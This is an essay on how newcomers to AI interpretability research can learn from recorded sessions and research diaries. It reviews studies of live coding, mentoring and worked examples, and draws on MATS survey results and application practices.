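In *The Effectiveness of Live-Coding to Teach Introductory Programming* (2013), Marc Rubin compared live coding with finished examples in an introductory course and concluded that live coding was at least as good. *The Impact of a Remote Live-Coding Pedagogy on Student Programming Processes, Grades, and Lecture Questions Asked* (Shah and colleagues, 2023) compared students' programming processes as well as their results in two online sections of a university's beginners' Python course. One section had live coding for the whole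 term and the other had finished code.

Shah and colleagues collected snapshots of the students' programs during assignments, which let them check for the habits that live coding is supposed to teach, such as building a program in small pieces and testing it along the way. They found little difference between the sections in these habits, in grades or in the questions students asked. The live-coding section had slightly better working habits but slightly lower grades.

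This is probably the most relevant negative result for recorded sessions. Students watched an expert's process for a whole term and mostly didn't adopt it, and the researchers measured the students' process directly as well as their exam scores. But an online lecture may be a weak form of live coding, because the teacher can't see when students are lost. The two sections of the course may also have differed for other reasons. Finally, a teacher demonstrating a beginner's exercise already knows how to write it, whereas Nanda didn't know the answer in his session on a model without positional embeddings. Students therefore see the teacher type in a sensible order but rarely see the teacher confused.

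### Stories of struggle

Records that show difficulty might also help by keeping people from giving up. *Even Einstein Struggled* (Lin-Siegler, Ahn and colleagues, 2016) tested this with 402 ninth- and tenth-grade students at schools in low-income areas of New York. The students read stories about Albert Einstein, Marie Curie and Michael Faraday. One version described the scientists' intellectual struggles, such as failed experiments. Another described their personal struggles, such as poverty, and a third covered only their achievements.

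Students who read either kind of struggle story later got better science grades than those who read about achievements. The effect was stronger among students who had been doing badly. Those who read about struggles were also more likely to say they felt connected to the scientists.

This result fits Nanda's wish to show how often research goes wrong. It also suggests that some of the benefit doesn't depend on technical content, since stories about poverty worked as well as stories about failed experiments. The students were taking compulsory science classes, though, whereas people who watch hours of interpretability research are already motivated. Each story was also about someone who eventually succeeded, which encourages persistence but doesn't help researchers decide when to give up.

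### How doctoral students improve

All these experiments last a term at most, while research skill takes years to develop. *Postdocs' Lab Engagement Predicts Trajectories of Ph.D. Students' Skill Development* (Feldon, Litson and colleagues, 2019) followed biology doctoral students in the United States for four years, long enough to see their research skills change. The researchers recruited 336 students from 53 universities and had complete enough data to analyse 297 of them. Each year, the students submitted a piece of research writing that nobody else had edited. Two raters who didn't know whose work it was scored each piece on twelve skills, including forming testable hypotheses, choosing controls, considering alternative explanations and recognising limitations.

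The students also reported who did what in their laboratories. When postdocs (researchers who have finished a doctorate but don't yet lead a group) took an active part in laboratory discussions, students had 4.2 times the odds of improving steadily over the four years. Merely having postdocs in the laboratory made no significant difference, and neither did anything the students reported about their supervisors' mentoring or laboratory activities.

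An odds ratio of 4.2 can correspond to a smaller ratio of probabilities. Suppose 20% of students improve steadily in laboratories where the postdocs keep quiet. That is odds of 1 to 4, and multiplying them by 4.2 gives a probability of about 51%. Students in laboratories where the postdocs speak up would then be about two and a half times as likely to improve, whereas the figure in the paper's abstract is more than four times. The estimate is also very uncertain, since the data are compatible with an odds ratio anywhere from 1.6 to 11.1.

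Some of the other results rest on very few people. Feldon and colleagues sorted the students into low-, medium- and high-scoring groups each year. Between the third and fourth years, students had 5.1 times the odds of moving up a group, or staying in the top one, if postdocs joined discussions, and 4.5 times if senior students did. But only 7% of students, about 20 people, moved up or stayed in the top group that year. The study also tested many possible predictors, so some of them might look important by chance.

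Nobody assigned the students to laboratories at random, so stronger students may have chosen groups with livelier discussions. Still, the pattern fits with Collins's laser builders, who learned by talking to people with hands-on experience. In interviews with 82 of the students, many described postdocs as valued mentors, most often for hands-on teaching and feedback on their work.

A process record gives a learner only part of this. They can hear a more experienced person reason about an unfinished problem, as a student at the back of a laboratory meeting would, but they can't ask questions or get feedback on their own draft. The study doesn't separate listening from taking part, so it can't show how much of the benefit a learner would get from a recording.

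It does hint that the most useful records might not come from the most senior people. A postdoc may remember more clearly what was confusing a few years ago, or may be around more often. If the clearer memory matters, the newcomer's account of getting stuck after replicating Othello-GPT could teach a beginner things Nanda no longer notices. That is speculative, but such accounts are also easier to get because newcomers far outnumber famous researchers.

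### What MATS alumni say

The closest evidence from alignment itself concerns mentoring, and it comes from asking people what helped them. MATS surveyed its former fellows in the third quarter of 2025 and got 123 replies, of which it analysed 106. When it asked how the programme had affected their careers, the most common answers were as follows:

| What alumni credited | Number of respondents |
|---|---|
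| Better research or technical skills | 32 |
| A stronger CV | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| A reference from their mentor | 21 |
| One-to-one support from the MATS team | 13 |

Skills are at the top of MATS's table, but MATS concludes in its commentary that connections and a stronger CV dominate and that alumni name skills less often. That conclusion makes more sense if MATS is grouping the CV, connections and references, which together received 75 mentions. Either way, only about 30% of the alumni in the analysis credited the programme with improving their skills, even though they had worked with a mentor for months.

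That figure is probably a poor measure of how much they learned. Someone can easily tell that a reference got them a job, but improved judgment is harder to notice and to trace to a source. Successful alumni are also more likely to answer a survey, as MATS points out. And a fellow who was already good at research might have gained mostly connections, which someone watching videos at home doesn't get. This matters when people recommend records as a substitute for a mentor, because mentors also provide introductions.

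The Kardas and O'Brien experiments are a reason to be careful with self-reports. People who had watched the dart video 20 times said they had learned more technique than people who had watched it once, but those who threw after 20 viewings scored no better. Viewers who say a research recording taught them a great deal may be right, but their report isn't enough to show that it did.

### From short tasks to research taste

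Much of an alignment researcher's work resembles the tasks in these experiments. Training a probe, patching an activation and tracking down a bug are short tasks whose results the learner can usually check. The evidence that beginners learn such procedures faster from examples is strong enough to expect the same in alignment, even if the effect isn't exactly 0.48. The expertise reversal effect should also apply to alignment, since it appears in subjects as different as mathematics and Shakespeare and was strongest among university students.

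Research taste is different because every new project is a new kind of problem. Sweller and Cooper's students gained nothing on problems with a different structure. Van Gog's students did gain, but the same circuit principles still applied to the new faults. It isn't clear what the corresponding principles would be for someone who has read about Othello-GPT and has to choose a project on deception in language models. A general lesson such as "study one narrow example deeply" may carry over, but an essay could state that in a sentence.

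The experiments also rely on examples, such as algebra solutions, whose steps are known to be right or whose errors somebody can point out. A diary has no such guarantee. Nanda's choice to skip his checks, for example, may just have been lucky. A researcher who copies such a choice may need months to find out whether it was a good one.

This delay also makes research taste very hard to study. Suppose a team wanted to test whether a set of annotated diaries raises the share of newcomers' projects that succeed from 30% to 45%, a large improvement. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, they would need about 160 people in each group to finish a project. That is 320 people, or nearly three full MATS cohorts. They would also need experts to judge which projects had succeeded, and the experts might disagree.

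A quicker experiment could use decision points from unpublished diaries. Learners would read each project up to a choice, pick what to do next and say how confident they were. Some would then spend ten hours on process records and others ten hours on essays of advice, and both groups would try a new set of decisions. A panel of researchers who didn't know how the projects had ended could rate the choices. This would measure agreement with experts, who may have poor taste, and it wouldn't test whether learners can think of options that aren't listed. But it would take a few weeks instead of a year and compare records with advice directly, which no existing experiment does.

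## How learners use these records

Most of the public evidence on how people use process records is in the comments under them. When Nanda posted the 2022 recording, he asked whether viewers found it useful and whether he should make a second half. Logan Riggs replied that five people had watched it together, pausing to predict what would come next. They had a lot of fun and wanted a second part, but couldn't think of any feedback.

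Garrett Baker answered more specifically, saying that they had learned a lot about designing experiments from the recording and had spotted a mistake in their own. Baker had been multiplying a network's weights together and plotting the results without any theory of how the network did the task. Some of the plots looked interesting, but Baker had no theory for them to support or contradict, and so had no idea what to do with them.

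This is good evidence that a recording can show someone what is wrong with their own work, though Baker wrote the comment before having much chance to act on it. Nanda also thought Baker's lesson was slightly too strong. He agreed that it helps to form hypotheses, but said that researchers sometimes can't know what to look for. For example, he hadn't expected a network to do modular addition (clock arithmetic) with trigonometry. It is harder but still valid to try the standard tools first and form a hypothesis from the results. A viewer who drew Baker's conclusion but didn't post it would have missed this correction.

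In 2024 Parker Conley compiled a list on LessWrong of videos in which skilled people show how they work, in fields from cooking to mathematics. The site's moderators promoted the list and readers suggested dozens more videos. Conley then asked for anecdotes about whether the videos had been useful. Conley was unsure of their benefit and suspected that the interest might be "novelty/insight-porn". Most of the comments just recommend more videos. A few describe a benefit, such as a better feel for hard sudoku puzzles or for how to use salt. People can check such improvements the same day, but a better sense of which research problems to choose would take much longer to check.

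View counts don't distinguish someone who plays Nanda's session in the background from someone who stops to predict each step. Learners' own accounts are more informative, but two recent ones don't mention preparing with recordings or diaries. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* is by someone who won a place with OpenAI's safety team in 2026 despite having no machine learning experience on their CV. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025) is by an applicant who received offers from three programmes. Both describe applying rather than studying, so the omission is only weak evidence that the records didn't matter.

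These records may also attract people to the field. One busy parent commented on Nanda's 2025 guide that they had been learning about interpretability since coming across one of his videos, though the video may have been a lecture rather than a recording of him doing research.

### Where recordings fit in Nanda's advice

Recordings play a small part in Nanda's guide. He advises newcomers to spend at most a month on the basics, then two to four weeks on throwaway projects of one to five days each, and then work in sprints of one or two weeks. He recommends his recordings in the first two stages to show what a tiny exploratory project looks like and how fast it should move, but not as a way to acquire research taste.

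This follows from how he thinks people learn. He groups research skills by how long a researcher waits for feedback, and advises learning the ones with the fastest feedback first. The last column of this table lists a suggested kind of record for each group.

| Skill | Typical wait for feedback | Record most likely to help |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and debugging an experiment | minutes to hours | a recorded session with its code |
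| Exploring without getting stuck | days | a long session with the confusion left in |
| Deciding whether to continue or change direction | weeks | a diary or notebook that includes abandoned work |
| Having good research ideas | months | an account of why a project began, such as Jenner's |

Nanda compares acquiring research taste to training a network on very little data. Doing more research provides more data, and a mentor provides it faster. Before asking a mentor whether to run experiment A or experiment B, he suggests, the learner should predict the answer and the reasoning behind it. If the prediction is wrong, the learner should find out what the mentor knew or noticed, repeat the argument back in their own words, and ask what they have missed. Nanda suggests reading papers in a similar way, by predicting the methods and results before looking at them, but warns that published papers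 are a biased sample.

A process record shows more of a researcher's decisions than a paper does, and a learner can try to predict each one before seeing it. Nobody corrects the learner's reconstruction of the reasoning, as a mentor would. But the record is available at any hour, whereas the pairs Nanda supervises at MATS get an hour and a half of his time a week.

Newcomers without a mentor have another reason not to spend too long on records. Nanda thinks they should mostly set research taste aside at first and work around their lack of it, for example by extending a published paper. Reading a diary takes up an evening they could spend on a small project of their own, so it may be worth doing occasionally but probably not every night.

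Nanda's guide also gives unusually exact advice on when to give up. He tells people to change their approach in early projects if they have learned nothing in two hours. Later, they should probably do so after five hours, and seriously consider dropping the problem after two days. An essay can set out these limits, but to use them a beginner has to recognise what counts as learning something, and a recording can help with that. A viewer can pause during the 15 minutes Nanda spent on the loss spikes, judge whether he is making progress, and then see whether he agrees.

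### Olah's taste exercises

Olah (2021) starts from the same problem in *Research Taste Exercises*. He defines taste more narrowly, as the ability to choose good problems, and points out that a researcher gets feedback on it only a few times a year. His exercises replace some of this with feedback that is less reliable but far more frequent.

In one exercise, the learner writes a list of research ideas and asks a respected mentor to rate each from 1 to 10. They then discuss any ratings they still disagree on after some thought. In another, the learner watches for other people trying ideas the learner has also had, and compares the results with what they expected. Seeing someone else try the idea can be uncomfortable, but the learner doesn't have to do the work of testing it. A process record, such as a research diary, makes this second exercise much more useful because it can show how close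 the researcher came to abandoning an idea, when the paper may show only that it worked.

In the other exercises, learners interview researchers about how they choose problems, read the history of science, and ask where their own research community has shown poor taste in the last few years. Habryka's conversation with Wentworth would be a good model for the interviews. For the last exercise, a learner could compare how Google DeepMind and Anthropic explained their decisions about sparse autoencoders, and try to state the best case for both.

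Olah calls his article a rough note, says he is hardly an expert, and thinks the exercises have occasionally helped people he mentored or managed. He also warns against trying to pick the perfect problem before getting any practical experience. He suggests helping with someone else's project, which teaches a lot without a long commitment.

Some researchers who replied to him distrusted mentors' judgment. Christian Szegedy said that most of his research errors came from listening to criticism from respected mentors, and that most of his best work was on ideas that everybody had at first called useless or uninteresting. Olah thought there was a lot of truth in this but warned of survivorship bias, since people whose unpopular ideas failed are less likely to offer advice. He also suspected that many doctoral students would struggle to set their own direction from the start. Still, Szegedy's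 objection applies to any exercise in which a learner predicts an expert's judgments, because the learner may get very good at predicting judgments that are wrong.

### Examples and practice at MATS

The application task for Nanda's stream at MATS combines examples with practice. Applicants can read successful write-ups from earlier rounds, along with his advice and a list of suggested problems, and can study for as long as they like beforehand. They then spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, on an interpretability problem of their choice, with up to two more hours to write a summary. Nanda assesses the result. The newcomer who found the D5 attention head in Othello-GPT was doing a task of this kind.

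Those terms applied in the summer of 2025. For the following round, *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (Ha, 2025) gave a deadline of 23 December. About 32 people would enter a five-week online phase in February and March 2026, and about eight of them would continue to a 12-week research phase from June to August. In the 2025 round, the online phase ended with a two-week sprint in pairs, which largely decided who advanced.

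The general MATS application works differently. Applications for the January 2027 cohort closed on 6 September 2026. Applicants for experimental work who pass the first stage take one or two standardised tests of research taste and technical skill. Those who advance then apply to particular mentors, who may set their own tests. Anyone who hopes to work with Nanda should therefore check whether he still sets the 12-hour task, though a learner can do it without applying.

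The order makes sense, since students in the algebra experiments also did well when they studied an example and then solved a similar problem. But the write-ups are all successes, and as finished reports they show applicants the standard they have to reach but much less about how anyone reached it. Applicants also can't tell from an acceptance or rejection which of their decisions were good. Someone practising alone could read a diary as well as a write-up, log each decision during the 12 hours, and ask a more experienced person to go through the log. If nobody is available, Nanda suggests spending at least an hour after each small project reviewing what worked, what didn't and what to do differently.

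Nanda reports that the median participant rated the online phase as 1.5 to 2.5 times as valuable as whatever else they would have done with the time. These ratings are self-reports to the person running the programme. More convincing evidence comes from one cohort, in which eight to ten people who didn't advance turned their sprint projects into papers with his help. But they had already passed a competitive selection, so a typical learner probably wouldn't do as well.

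MATS's test of research taste resembles the exercise with decision points proposed earlier. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* describes the 2026 version, which gave applicants about an hour and a half to suggest hypotheses about a fictional AI scenario and prioritize follow-ups. The applicant thought the test rewarded sound reasoning without overconfidence, and didn't find it easy to prepare for. Astra, another fellowship, gives applicants a topic and five hours to form hypotheses, run experiments and prepare a 30-minute presentation, according to *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*.

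A programme could use these tests to answer Conley's question, though the result would mean much more if the programme first showed that the scores predict how well people do research later.

### Predicting the next step

The five people who paused Nanda's video could have learned more by writing their predictions down, since it is easy to remember a vague guess as a correct one. The Othello-GPT diary is good material for this. A reader could stop just after Nanda wonders whether linear probes did badly because the players take turns, list Nanda's possible next steps, and give each one a probability.

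| Possible next step | Reader's probability | Outcome | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look for the pattern in more neurons | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Train separate linear probes on odd and even moves | 0.3 | 1 | 0.49 |
| Anything else | 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 |

The outcome is 1 for the step Nanda took and 0 for the others. Adding up the last column gives the Brier score, a standard measure of how good a forecast was:

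Brier score = sum of (probability − outcome)² = 0.25 + 0.49 + 0.04 = 0.78.

Scores range from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for the worst possible one. This reader did slightly worse than someone with no idea, who would give each option a probability of one third and score 0.67. Probabilities of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 would have scored 0.26.

People get their best expected Brier score by stating the probabilities they believe. If a reader's beliefs are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, stating them gives an expected score of 0.62. Putting everything on the first option gives 0 half the time and 2 otherwise, for a worse average of 1. The exercise is therefore a useful check on overconfidence, a particular danger for beginners. Nanda has found that people tend to become convinced of their ideas well before their intuitions are any good.

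But this score measures only how well the reader predicted Nanda, and his choice wasn't necessarily the best. For example, a reader who expected him to follow up the alternating attention heads would score badly despite spotting a clue he missed. So it is worth separately writing down what you would do, and why, before reading on.

Predicting results also helps, because they don't depend on anyone's taste. Before finding out how well the new probes did, the reader might give a 0.7 chance that their accuracy was well above the roughly 80% of earlier linear probes. It was, so the prediction scores (0.7 − 1)² + (0.3 − 0)² = 0.18, compared with 0.5 for a 50/50 forecast. Someone who predicts Nanda's choices well but his results badly has probably learned his habits without understanding the network.

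One score is mostly luck, so a learner needs to make perhaps 20 predictions, using several researchers' records, before the average is informative. The exercise works only for people who don't know how the project turned out. A friend can help by dividing a diary into parts and handing them over one at a time. In a group, everyone should write down their numbers before anyone speaks, or the most confident person's guess will influence the rest.

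### Choosing by level and age

A beginner who can't yet train a probe should choose a record that explains the code, and run that code alongside it. The prediction exercise would be mostly guesswork, because the learner doesn't know the options yet. After a few small projects, the learner can skip the explanations and go straight to the decision points. People who can already carry out a project well should look for accounts of how researchers chose or dropped problems. These are harder to find and are usually text rather than video.

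The age of a record matters too, because alignment research changes quickly. In his 2022 session, Nanda writes most of the code by hand, with some suggestions from Copilot. By September 2025 he was telling people to make language models a core part of writing research code, though he still advised them to write things themselves first when learning a new library. He thought better models were a large part of why his newer MATS fellows were doing so much better than those of six months before.

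A fellow who attended MATS from January to March 2026 used a coding agent for all their code. They found they could supervise two real experiments at once, but when they tried four, all four had serious logical flaws because the fellow couldn't keep track of everything. The agent also needed close checking. When asked to arrange a blind review, in which the reviewer shouldn't know what behaviour a dataset was meant to show, it would often name the behaviour in the filename. The fellow needed to be good at catching such mistakes far more than at typing code quickly, and a recording from 2022 can't show learners how to do that.

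Experiments can also run faster now. The same fellow used to leave them running overnight, then realised that 32 graphics processors could do in half an hour what two did in eight hours. Both runs use 16 processor-hours, so they cost about the same. Someone who learned from Rahtz's diary to spend days thinking before a slow run might now do better to pay for a faster one, if they have the funding.

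The problems researchers work on have changed too. Nanda's guide lists work on toy models trained on simple algorithmic tasks, including his own earlier research, among the field's past fads. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, Smith and their colleagues at Google DeepMind write that over the previous year they had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering towards problems that bear more directly on safety. According to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), Anthropic's team also now gives much more attention to work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including investigations into why a model misbehaved.

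Old records are still useful for learning techniques. Nanda's guide lists activation patching and linear probes among the essential techniques, and the Othello-GPT diary shows both on a network small enough for a beginner to study. He also tells people not to worry about novelty in their first throwaway projects. But the diary doesn't show that board games are a good subject for a learner's next paper. In September 2026, Nanda's MATS profile described his interest as problems that researchers can study on today's models, such as detecting deception or finding out why a model did something worrying. A record of one of those investigations would probably be more useful to a newcomer now than another session on a toy transformer.

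It is worth spending ten minutes on the researcher's latest post before starting an old record, to see what they have changed their mind about. A language model can also list which tools in the record are obsolete, but the learner should check its answer against the libraries' documentation.

### Signs of misuse

The easiest mistake is to watch recordings instead of doing research. Nanda warns against spending months reading papers before writing any code, and watching recordings carries the same risk, perhaps a greater one because it feels closer to research. One recent graduate commented under his guide that they kept following links from one piece of advice to the next, each telling them to do something different, and learned much less than if they had just tried something. A learner who has watched three sessions without making a plot of their own should stop and make one.

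Copying one researcher's habits is harder to notice, because the habits may be good ones. The MATS fellow's team explored for about five of its 12 weeks before choosing a project, while the fellow's impression was that most other teams explored for two weeks or less. Both approaches can presumably work, but someone who had followed only one team might think its schedule was essential. The fellow also estimated that most people there worked 10 to 12 hours on weekdays, and found this surprisingly sustainable because MATS took care of meals, housing and most other distractions. A student who copies the hours without that support may end up exhausted. It is safer to compare records by at least two researchers and be slow to adopt any habit that appears in only one.

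People also make rules out of lucky choices, such as Nanda's decision to train his probes before checking more neurons. They can guard against this by recording the lesson with its conditions, which here were that the test was quick and would have exposed a wrong idea at once. Readers can then see whether those conditions hold before they skip a check in their own project. If their experiment takes a week and could fail for six different reasons, Nanda's success with a quick test is no reason to skip the check.
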